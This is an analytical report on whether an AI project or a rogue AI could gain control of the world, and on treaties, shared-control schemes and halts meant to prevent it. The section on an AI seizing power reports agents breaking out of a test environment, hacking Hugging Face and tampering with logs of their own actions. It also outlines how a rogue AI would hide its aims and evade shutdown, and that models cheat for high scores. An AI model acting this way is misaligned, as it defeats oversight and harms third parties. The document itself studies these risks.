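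Luck is a poorer explanation for why so few states have nuclear weapons, because that depends on separate decisions by dozens of governments. American promises to defend allies influenced some of those decisions, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not fully explain the outcome. Neither the treaty nor the promises required a world government.

The Cold War record is a weaker guide to engineered pandemics. For most of that period, few people outside large state programmes could have made a pathogen capable of killing millions. If thousands of people gain that ability, decades of restraint by governments will be little help in judging whether all of them can be stopped.

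## Whether one AI or one AI project could gain control of the world

Agreements on weapons and disease have bound states that could not simply overrule one another, but an AI project with a large enough lead could overrule everyone, whatever they had agreed. People disagree about whether any project could gain such a lead and whether the rest of the world would let it.

### The argument for a single winner

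Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill set out the case in *AGI and World Government*, the note in which Forethought describes a "de facto world government". It has four main steps:

1. If alignment is achievable, whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whom it will obey. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which would also settle any question that the AI's written principles left unclear.
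2. The board would then control the AGI and every later system that the AGI helped to build.
3. A large enough intelligence explosion would quickly turn AGI into superintelligence. Unless others acted fast, this would give the project a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The project would then decide what happened next to the world.

The project might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm every other military power without bloodshed, or stop rivals from building their own superintelligence. Hadshar and MacAskill call these examples speculative. The project could also give its power away, for instance by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to.

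The third step is nearly true by definition, because a "large enough" explosion is one that produces the advantage. The dispute is over how likely such an explosion is. Hadshar and MacAskill think this depends on its speed, duration and concentration. A fast explosion gives others little time to respond. A long one lets the leader develop much more capable systems, while a short one might leave it only slightly ahead.

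Concentration is how far the project can get without outside help. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes intelligence explosions by the feedback loops that drive them. AI could write better AI software, design better chips or build more chips. A project could improve software inside its own data centres, but it would need chip designers and factories for the rest. These are spread across many companies in several countries, and each company could demand something in return for its help.

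A private company is the least likely kind of project to gain control of the world. Its government starts with far more force, can monitor what the company does, and can take it over once it becomes alarmingly powerful. A government's own project has no higher authority over it, but other countries could still threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips until that government shared its models. This would be harder if the project belonged to a coalition that included the main chipmaking countries.

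Hadshar and MacAskill conclude that nobody can currently rule out an explosion that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated. That is a good reason to prepare for one, but their conclusion is consistent with a chance of either 2 per cent or 50 per cent.

### How a lead in time becomes a lead in capability

AI companies today are often only months apart, but the same lead gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. If two projects follow the same path and capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader is 2^(lead ÷ doubling time) times as capable as the other project. The table treats a month as four weeks.

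| Doubling time | Two-month lead | Three-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 3.4 times |
| One month | 4 times | 8 times | 128 times |
| Two weeks | 16 times | 64 times | About 16,000 times |

The top row is closest to the recent pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), cites estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year and that the computing power used in training grows four to five times. "Effective compute", the product of the two, therefore doubles in a little under four months.

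A faster explosion widens the gap but does not make it last longer. A follower on the same path still reaches the leader's present level two months later. If progress then levels off, the follower catches up completely. The leader would therefore have about two months to use its advantage, perhaps by stopping the follower.

The gap would last longer if only the leader automated its research. Suppose the leader starts two months ahead, then doubles its capability every month for half a year while the follower continues to double every four months. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows from 1.4 to 32. The follower might narrow the gap by stealing the leader's models or learning how the leader automated its research.

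None of these ratios measures political or military power, and a given ratio doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in what an AI can do. By the estimates Cunningham and colleagues use, 16 times the effective compute corresponds to about 18 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. A government with the newer model could write software much faster than one with the older model, but it would not have 16 times as many soldiers, ships or allies.

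History also doesn't show how much control a given technological lead brings. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it could not stop the Soviet Union from dominating Eastern Europe or building its own bomb. An advantage is decisive only if it lets one side do something specific that the other cannot survive or prevent, such as finding every hidden missile submarine. The size of a lead is therefore not enough to predict whether it would be decisive.

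### How far ahead the leaders are

So far, no company has kept a long lead. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at or near the top of most public rankings for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have repeatedly overtaken one another.

Followers are also fairly close behind the leaders. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best models anyone can download were on average about three months behind the best closed ones. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Both estimates compare released models and could quickly go out of date.

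Companies may be further ahead than their products suggest, because they use new models internally before selling them. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 by late August. Most of the increase came after late July. His best guess is that staff had gained access to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. If he is right, the company used the model for more than a month before competitors could test it.

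The record is therefore evidence against a project starting an intelligence explosion with a lead of several years. It is weaker evidence against a project winning from a lead of a few months, because the companies overtook one another while people still did most of the research. But with so many competitors close behind, a project trying to make its lead permanent would have to stop several companies and at least one other powerful state within months.

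### Whether AI research is feeding on itself

AI systems do a fast-growing share of AI companies' own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff once copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and how coding agents later came to write entire files. The 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion by Chan, Winter and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, cites newer figures from the company. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, these figures show that AI did 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development with only light human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. The company made these measurements itself, and AI's share of the work does not necessarily equal its contribution to progress.

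Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots in an orchard that pick the low-hanging fruit. On this view, progress could be impressive at first and then slow down. An experiment by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, gives the comparison some support. It used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each further 1 per cent gain took people about $2,500 worth of work. Six AI models then tried to improve on the record from March 2026, with budgets of up to $10,000, and made only small contributions. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4 per cent. The agents started after most of the easy gains had been made, so the test is better evidence about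 difficult research than about everyday engineering.

Chan and colleagues consider what would happen if AI took over all of the research. The important quantity is r, the return to research effort, which is roughly how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. If r is greater than 1, each improvement supplies more than enough new research capacity to produce the next one, and progress accelerates. 董's Chinese press account, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, reports central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If research were fully automated and such returns continued, AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year's progress would then take five weeks, and a four-month doubling time would shrink to 12 days, shorter than in the bottom row of the table above.

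Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself, so that progress would accelerate even without more human researchers or training compute. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, the gain in research effort from more capable AI, and the gain in AI capability from better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the gain in capability at 6.5, which means that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch index. The gain in research effort must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

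Cunningham and colleagues' best estimate is that productivity grows by 9 per cent for each point a model gains. Anthropic staff said in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit to productivity was unclear. Growth of 9 per cent per point over 16 points gives a factor of four, while growth of 15 per cent would give a factor of more than nine. Cunningham and colleagues think even the factor of four is very likely an overestimate.

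This result is less secure than comparing 9 per cent with 15 per cent suggests. If r is 1.9, the top of the range in the paper by Chan and colleagues, the threshold falls to about 8 per cent and the loop would already sustain itself, but only just. If r is 1.2, the threshold is about 13 per cent and the loop would not sustain itself. The 9 per cent is also an average since early 2025, and the effect has probably grown. Two of the paper's authors write in an informal note, METR (2026), that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

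Several things could still slow AI progress. Training a leading model can take three months or more, no matter how many AI researchers a project has, so a two-week doubling time would require several large improvements during a single training run, all from changes that need little new training. Researchers also compete for the same chips to run experiments, and good natural data may become too scarce after 2028. Cunningham and colleagues add that progress might accelerate first in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. A project could then have superhuman programmers but no comparable advantage in diplomacy or in running an occupied country.

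Forecasts differ as much as the models do. In an August 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, while the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, gave 8 per cent. The survey predates the 2026 figures. According to *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026), Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, but they also call an explosion far from certain. More data may not settle the matter. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop whose participants disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or level off, and who could fit much of the same evidence into either view.

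### AI as a normal technology

Some critics dispute the starting assumptions of this debate. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but they expect the change to take decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Factories gained little from electric motors at first, because owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. A hospital or an army likewise has to test an AI system, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and change how people work.

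Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. Humans dominate the planet largely because of the tools and institutions they have built, and people can refuse to give an AI control of these. A project with much better models than its rivals would therefore still have to get those models into factories, government offices and military units, many of which other people control.

Evidence from the wider economy is consistent with this so far. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three.

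The argument that AI will be adopted slowly fits AI companies much less well. If Anthropic's figures are right, they changed how they do research within months, though adoption should be easiest there, since the staff understand the technology and can test its work on a computer. An attempt to take over the world might also need only a few early adopters. A hacking unit could use a new model on the day it finished training, long before any hospital did. Slow adoption is therefore a much stronger objection to a project that must automate nearly the whole economy than to one that could win through cyberattacks alone. Nobody has shown that cyberattacks alone could defeat a nuclear power.

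### What could stop the leader

The leading AI company's own government could seize its offices and data centres, arrest its managers or cut off its electricity. But the government would have to notice the danger first, and the company may know much more than its regulators about what its newest model can do. Officials may also hesitate if the armed forces depend on the company's systems. This check works only within one country, because a government that takes over the company also gains its technological lead. The rest of the world would still face a dominant project, which would then have the backing of an army.

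Supply chains give foreigners some influence over the leading AI project. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. An intelligence explosion that needed much more hardware would depend on both companies, and on new power stations and data centres that neighbours may oppose. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But the leader could keep using its existing chips during an embargo on new ones. If it could reach superintelligence through better software alone, the embargo might not hinder it until after it had won.

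Nuclear weapons are harder to overcome. If a rival had 300 warheads and the leader destroyed or disabled 98 per cent of them in a surprise attack, six would remain, enough to destroy several large cities. AI could help the leader to find submarines, break into command systems and intercept missiles, but the leader could not test the whole plan in advance. Nuclear deterrence is less useful against slow domination. If the leader captured foreign markets, bought influence and quietly disrupted rival AI projects, any single step might not seem worth a nuclear war.

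States could also attack the project before it finished. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if a state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, rivals would sabotage its AI project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A rival could start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb it. Since every state would expect this, none should find such a bid worthwhile. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already in roughly this position, and want them to make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack, letting others inspect large data centres and keeping them away from cities.

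The analogy with Cold War deterrence is weakest on timing. In the Cold War, each side promised to retaliate after an attack that everyone would notice. To stop a rival's AI project, a state has to act before the project succeeds, on uncertain intelligence about how close it is. Satellites can find a huge building that uses as much electricity as a city, but they can't detect a better algorithm inside it. The target could hide copies of its models elsewhere, spread its training across many sites or put its computers underground. Wrecking one data centre might then delay the project by only a few months, and could start a war. A state in the lead that expected sabotage would also have good reason to hurry and skip safety tests.

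According to 董, Chan and colleagues warn that a country might turn a slight lead in military research or cyberspace into a decisive one, and that this could prompt its rivals to strike first. Rivals might therefore check a leading country by starting the kind of war that existential risk researchers want to avoid.

Two to seven months is little time for any of this, so governments would have to prepare most of these responses before they knew whether an explosion was coming.

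### An AI that seized power for itself

Everything so far assumes that the leading project controls its AI. An AI acting without human direction would start in a weaker position than a company or state, which already owns data centres, pays staff and has police to protect it. The AI would have to hide its aims, keep copies of itself running where nobody could switch them off, and find money or human helpers. It would also need to control or replace the people who maintain power stations and make chips, or it would eventually stop working. To rule the world, it would have to do all this while governments, and perhaps other AI systems, tried to stop it.

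Incidents in 2026 show that some of the early steps are possible. In July, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tasks in a supposedly isolated environment. According to 董, the agents coordinated through an improvised message board, obtained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their own actions. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of other cases in which models had done something an outside evaluator might consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm.

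The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that many copies of an AI can work together against their operator's rules, and that a leading developer can fail to contain them. It is much weaker evidence that they would try to rule anyone. The agents were already working on a hacking test, so breaking into a computer system was an extreme version of their task. They did not hold territory, control a physical industry or stop people from investigating them afterwards. OpenAI later paused training its most capable models, so people could still interrupt the process that produces such agents.

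Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of a standard method for training chatbots with human feedback, finds the incident more alarming. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents a series of lectures in which he argued that it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and did not aim for a complete takeover. He expects future systems to have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons. He would put the chance of an AI takeover at about even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He also thinks an uncontrolled group of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed.

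These are one expert's judgements, and much of what needs explaining is how an AI would acquire the missing ambition. Christiano expects this to happen because developers train models to get high scores, and models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. A model might come to treat human supervision as another obstacle to a high score. But an AI that overthrew one government would still be far from controlling the world, since other states would have their armies and would now know what they were facing.

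A rogue AI would not always start from nothing. If a project had already handed most of its research, security and planning to an AI, the AI could take over the project's chips, its lead over its rivals and its legal protection. The project's board might keep giving orders for some time before it learned that the AI no longer followed them.

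## Whether control of a dominant AI could be shared or limited

If the first AGI project could become a world government, the rules of its governing board would amount to a world constitution. Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill tentatively suggest what those rules should be in the same Forethought note that makes the case for a single winner. They claim that the prospect of world rule makes each proposed rule more desirable than it would otherwise be, not that each is best overall.

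### A coalition of democracies

Hadshar and MacAskill would rather have a government lead the project than a company. A company would probably align its AGI to its chief executive or its board. The chief executive might then become a dictator, and even if he didn't, the company's largest shareholders would hold power over the world. Democracies have long experience of trying to restrain rulers, which company rules were never designed to do. They also expect governments to take over any private project that gets close to AGI, probably in a hurry and without inviting other countries.

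Critics can reply that a government already has an army, and that giving it AGI as well would remove one of the few bodies able to resist it. Hadshar and MacAskill concede that governments face fewer checks than companies and might be worse at keeping an AI aligned. They propose involving several governments, so that if one becomes more authoritarian, the others can oppose it.

Only democracies would be partners. The United States would have to give up a great deal of power to join a global democracy, and pressing for one might lead it to go ahead with the project alone. Hadshar and MacAskill also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people approved of government by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. But people who approve of a strong leader at home may not want a foreign one to rule the world.

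They add that a wider membership would bring little extra diversity of moral views, because moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number by 100 million, while moving from there to 8 billion multiplies it by only 80. Measuring representation by ratios is odd, because it makes the step from one person to 80 people as valuable as the step from 100 million people to everyone alive.

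Each member would have a fixed number of votes. If votes changed with population, a country could win control by creating digital citizens, or by using artificial wombs and robots to raise children. Larger countries would have more votes, because if every country had one, about 100 small states would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Hadshar and MacAskill accept that fixed weights could become very unfair as populations changed. They want the first arrangements to expire after a set number of years anyway, because they expect people to design a better system with more time to think and help from AGI.

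MacAskill gives the details in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. The founders would be the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries important to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join later. The members would hire one or more AI companies to do the work and stop all other training of the most advanced models. He is sure many of the specifics are wrong, but thinks a concrete plan is easier to criticise.

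The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that agreed to stop training such models themselves would share 10 per cent, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. The founders have about 9 per cent of the world's people, so the other 91 per cent would be guaranteed only 10 per cent of the shares. MacAskill calls this unrepresentative and unjust, but he thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to one country making all the decisions.

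Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes. In his summary, MacAskill also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, but he leaves this condition, which the plan may depend on, out of the draft treaty. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 per cent, or 67.5 per cent of the votes. It could then make even the major decisions alone, unless the treaty counted the companies' shares in the total.

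### How many leaders would have to collude

Hadshar and MacAskill use a very simple model to argue for shared control. They suppose that each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of having authoritarian aims, and that several leaders would have to cooperate to make the project an autocracy. If there are four leaders and their aims are independent, the chance that all four have authoritarian aims is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent.

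Leaders' aims are unlikely to be independent. A war, a wave of terrorism or an international political movement could push them all in the same direction. Suppose 5 of the 20 percentage points come from a shared shock that makes every leader authoritarian at once. Each leader's chance of having authoritarian aims without the shock is then about 15.8 per cent, which keeps each leader's total at 20 per cent. The chance that all four have authoritarian aims becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158⁴, or about 5 per cent, which is some 30 times the chance if their aims were independent.

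The result also depends on which leaders the plot needs. The table applies the same assumptions to MacAskill's nine founders.

| Leaders who must have authoritarian aims | If their aims are independent | With the shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| Four particular leaders | 0.16% | 5.1% |
| Any four of the nine | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| The American president and at least five of the other eight | 0.2% | 5.1% |
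| One leader who can act alone | 20% | 20% |

MacAskill's rule for major decisions does nearly as well as the original model when it requires two-thirds of the founders to agree. Adding members would hardly help against a shared shock, though. Requiring all nine leaders to agree would lower the chance to about one in two million if they decided independently, but the chance with the shock would stay at 5 per cent.

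These figures apply to a single set of leaders. With 50 successive sets, each independent of the last, a risk of 0.16 per cent would grow to about 8 per cent. This favours a short mandate, provided that whatever replaces it is safer.

The bottom row matters most, because a member that physically controls the data centres may not need partners. Half of the project's computing power would be on American territory. MacAskill suggests two protections against an American seizure. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and give each founder a part. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

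MacAskill proposes the split only if it is technically feasible. A data centre needs the weights to run the model, so whoever guards the building might find a way to copy them. Soldiers might also disable a kill switch before anyone abroad could use it. If the switches worked and each founder could use one alone, a single leader could shut the project down, perhaps to extort the others. The protections would therefore have to work against the country with the best access to the machines, and engineers would have to show that they do before the AI became valuable enough to steal.

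### The Intelsat precedent

The model for this plan is Intelsat, the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) describes how the United States chose to share a technology it could have developed alone. The United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and it wanted to win over developing countries. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which would mainly have served rich countries.

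The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements for Intelsat in 1964, only two years after Congress passed the necessary law. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5 points from other members. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 points between them, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the world by 1969.

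The other members had accepted American control under the interim agreements partly because they had been promised new terms. Talks began in 1969, and definitive agreements replaced the interim ones in 1973. The new agreements capped the American share at 40 per cent and ended the management role of COMSAT, the American company that had run the system. The United States gave up this control even though its negotiators had wanted the interim terms to last as long as possible.

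The satellite precedent is good evidence that a leading state will sometimes share a strategic technology and later accept less power, but it is much weaker evidence about AGI. Everyone expected America's lead in satellites to shrink, so it gave up influence it would probably have lost anyway. An AGI project might be far stronger at the end of its mandate than at the start. MacAskill's treaty would require definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, but the other members might be unable to make Washington negotiate seriously. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if it expects its dominance to grow. They leave open whether anyone could enforce an agreement against a member with a decisive strategic advantage.

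America's allies would start with more influence than they had in the 1960s, when the United States could build satellites without them. It now needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its AI chips. The allies would have to use this influence before the project had all the chips it needed or could make its own.

### A convention before the explosion

MacAskill has also proposed a global convention to settle the rules just before an intelligence explosion. Experts would agree in advance on the signs that one was about to start, such as test results and levels of investment, and a panel would decide when AI had crossed the threshold. The United States would promise in advance to stop frontier development for a month once it had. Other countries that verifiably did the same could send delegates to the convention.

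The convention would draft treaties on problems that existing law barely covers. Delegates would have to decide whether to restrict further AI development, how to control new weapons, who could claim resources in space, and what rights digital minds should have. They would also look for ways to protect democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police.

MacAskill thinks politicians would find it easier to act if a process that might otherwise seem gradual had a definite starting point. By that point the danger would be clearer, AI could help with the drafting, and other countries could still threaten the leading one. The United States should also be able to accept a month's pause. If Chinese models were still seven months behind American ones, their average lag up to January 2026, and China did not pause, the American lead would shrink to six months.

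A month is very little time for so many treaties. Intelsat's members needed more than two years to agree on new terms for a satellite network. MacAskill expects delegates to do much of the writing in advance, as the drafters of constitutions often have, and says they could extend the pause. The panel might also declare an intelligence explosion that never comes, or notice a fast one too late.

The United States might ignore the treaties once it had superintelligence. MacAskill replies that it might choose to keep its word, and that the treaties could include safeguards, such as a requirement to develop later systems jointly. But other countries would have reason to doubt its goodwill, and joint development would raise the problem of who controls the data centres again.

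### Rivals outside and the AI inside

A project that might rule the world gives other states a reason to steal its model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb its data centres. Hadshar and MacAskill would therefore offer those states a share of the benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. Under MacAskill's treaty, countries that stopped training the largest models and did not attack members would get a fraction of the profits, access to some of the project's AI, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

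The promise about sovereignty is the hardest to make credible, because the project could break it once it became powerful enough. Outsiders might trust the promise more if they had some power inside the project, such as access to a kill switch. But Hadshar and MacAskill are reluctant to give formal power to authoritarian states, which include the rivals most able to attack. MacAskill would encourage China to join and buy shares, though it could never outvote the United States.

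Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers the same danger for a project run only by the American government. She wants a special division to prepare for sabotage and military threats, and a plan for using any decisive advantage without violence or taking away rivals' sovereignty. She admits this may be impossible and says the project should then put diplomacy first. She also wants Congress to create a board of technical experts with binding authority to approve or reject major steps, such as training a new model. Such a board could stop a reckless project director, but a president with control of the army might ignore it.

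All these rules assume that the AI will obey the people who vote. Hadshar and MacAskill think a project's design affects the risk of autocracy more than the risk of misalignment. MacAskill adds that a project without close competitors could slow down or pause for months while researchers made its systems safer. This would help if a few extra months were enough, but if nobody knew how to control a superintelligence, the countries' votes would have no effect on it once it was built.

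### Proposals not to build it

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, thinks nobody should build superintelligence for now. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that it would take power from its makers rather than give them more, so no arrangement for sharing control would work. He worries most about AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. Systems with only one or two of these qualities can remain useful tools. For example, a program that predicts protein shapes is very capable but neither general nor autonomous.

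Aguirre would cap the computing power used to train any AI at 10²⁷ operations, the individual calculations a chip performs, and limit how fast a system can run. He would also impose strict legal liability on developers who combine the three dangerous qualities. MacAskill's treaty uses the same number, but its members could train larger models with the project's permission. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) had already proposed combining a global cap with a multinational consortium to build AGI.

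The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a stricter draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit, and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone whose hardware exceeds the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered, monitored facility.

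The speed of an H100 chip helps explain why the draft sets the limit on chips so low. Each H100 can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while 100,000 would reach Aguirre's 10²⁷ in nine or ten months. Small unregistered clusters therefore pose little threat unless people secretly link many of them.

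Inspectors would first have to know where the chips are. New ones are fairly easy to trace, because so few factories make them, but companies and governments have already bought millions. Inspectors would also need to know what registered chips are doing, since the same data centre can serve customers or train a forbidden model. They could examine records, test samples of the work or rely on controls built into the chips. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that an American project develop such methods early, so that it could join an international agreement on limits if AGI turned out to be too dangerous.

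Research is much harder to monitor than chips. Algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year. If that continued for five years, a training run just under the draft treaty's limit would achieve as much as a run 243 times as large does today, which is about a quarter of Aguirre's limit. The draft therefore bans research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty impossible to verify. A few people with a whiteboard could still break that rule, and monitoring them could require surveillance of scientists who had done nothing wrong.

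Somebody would then have to act against violators. The draft favours economic pressure first but would permit sabotage and military strikes on data centres as a last resort, even in countries that had not joined. If the United States and China agreed, they could probably force most other states to comply without creating a world government. But they could not safely use force against each other, and everyone else would live under rules set by two powers. A neutral agency would be fairer, but if it could enter any data centre, restrict research and call for force, it would have powers like those the Soviet Union rejected in the Baruch Plan of 1946.

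Such an agency would still have less power than a body that controlled a superintelligence. Its officials might abuse their access or take bribes, but they would have no superintelligence with which to replace everyone who resisted them. As long as it holds, a halt therefore seems less likely than a shared project to end in permanent tyranny. But a state that secretly broke the halt could gain a lead over those that complied. Countries would also have to decide when to lift it, and they might not agree if they judged the danger differently.

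### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

The United Nations has the widest membership but no power over AI developers. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarizes research to inform policy but may not prescribe it. The dialogue is a forum for governments, companies and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can inspect a data centre or order anyone to stop training a model. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, with the United States voting against.

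The United States has been more willing to deal with China directly. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

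The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese state media outlet Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government had explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it. No formal session of the new dialogue seems to have been reported by early December.

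If an AI escaped or attacked another country's systems, a quick explanation through the incident channel might prevent retaliation. But the channel depends on each side telling the truth, and neither it nor the dialogue obliges anyone to accept inspectors or limit training. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Trump told other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). That position seems to rule out a treaty with international inspectors for as long as he holds it, though perhaps not a project that the United States largely controlled.

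The newest commitments come from companies. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a White House accord on internal oversight in late September and met officials again on 3 December. According to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), they agreed that by the end of December they would hire external auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls that keep their models from entering computer systems unexpectedly. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* adds that an independent committee of each company's board must meet by 31 January to review its compliance.

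The accord is voluntary, and it gives the government no legal power to punish a company that misses a deadline or to stop it from training a model. In 2023, Miotti and Wasil rejected voluntary commitments as insufficient. An auditor might still find a hidden loyalty in a model, or discover that a few executives had exclusive access to it, if the company let the auditor look. But the companies hire their own auditors, and foreign governments have no say in what the auditors examine.
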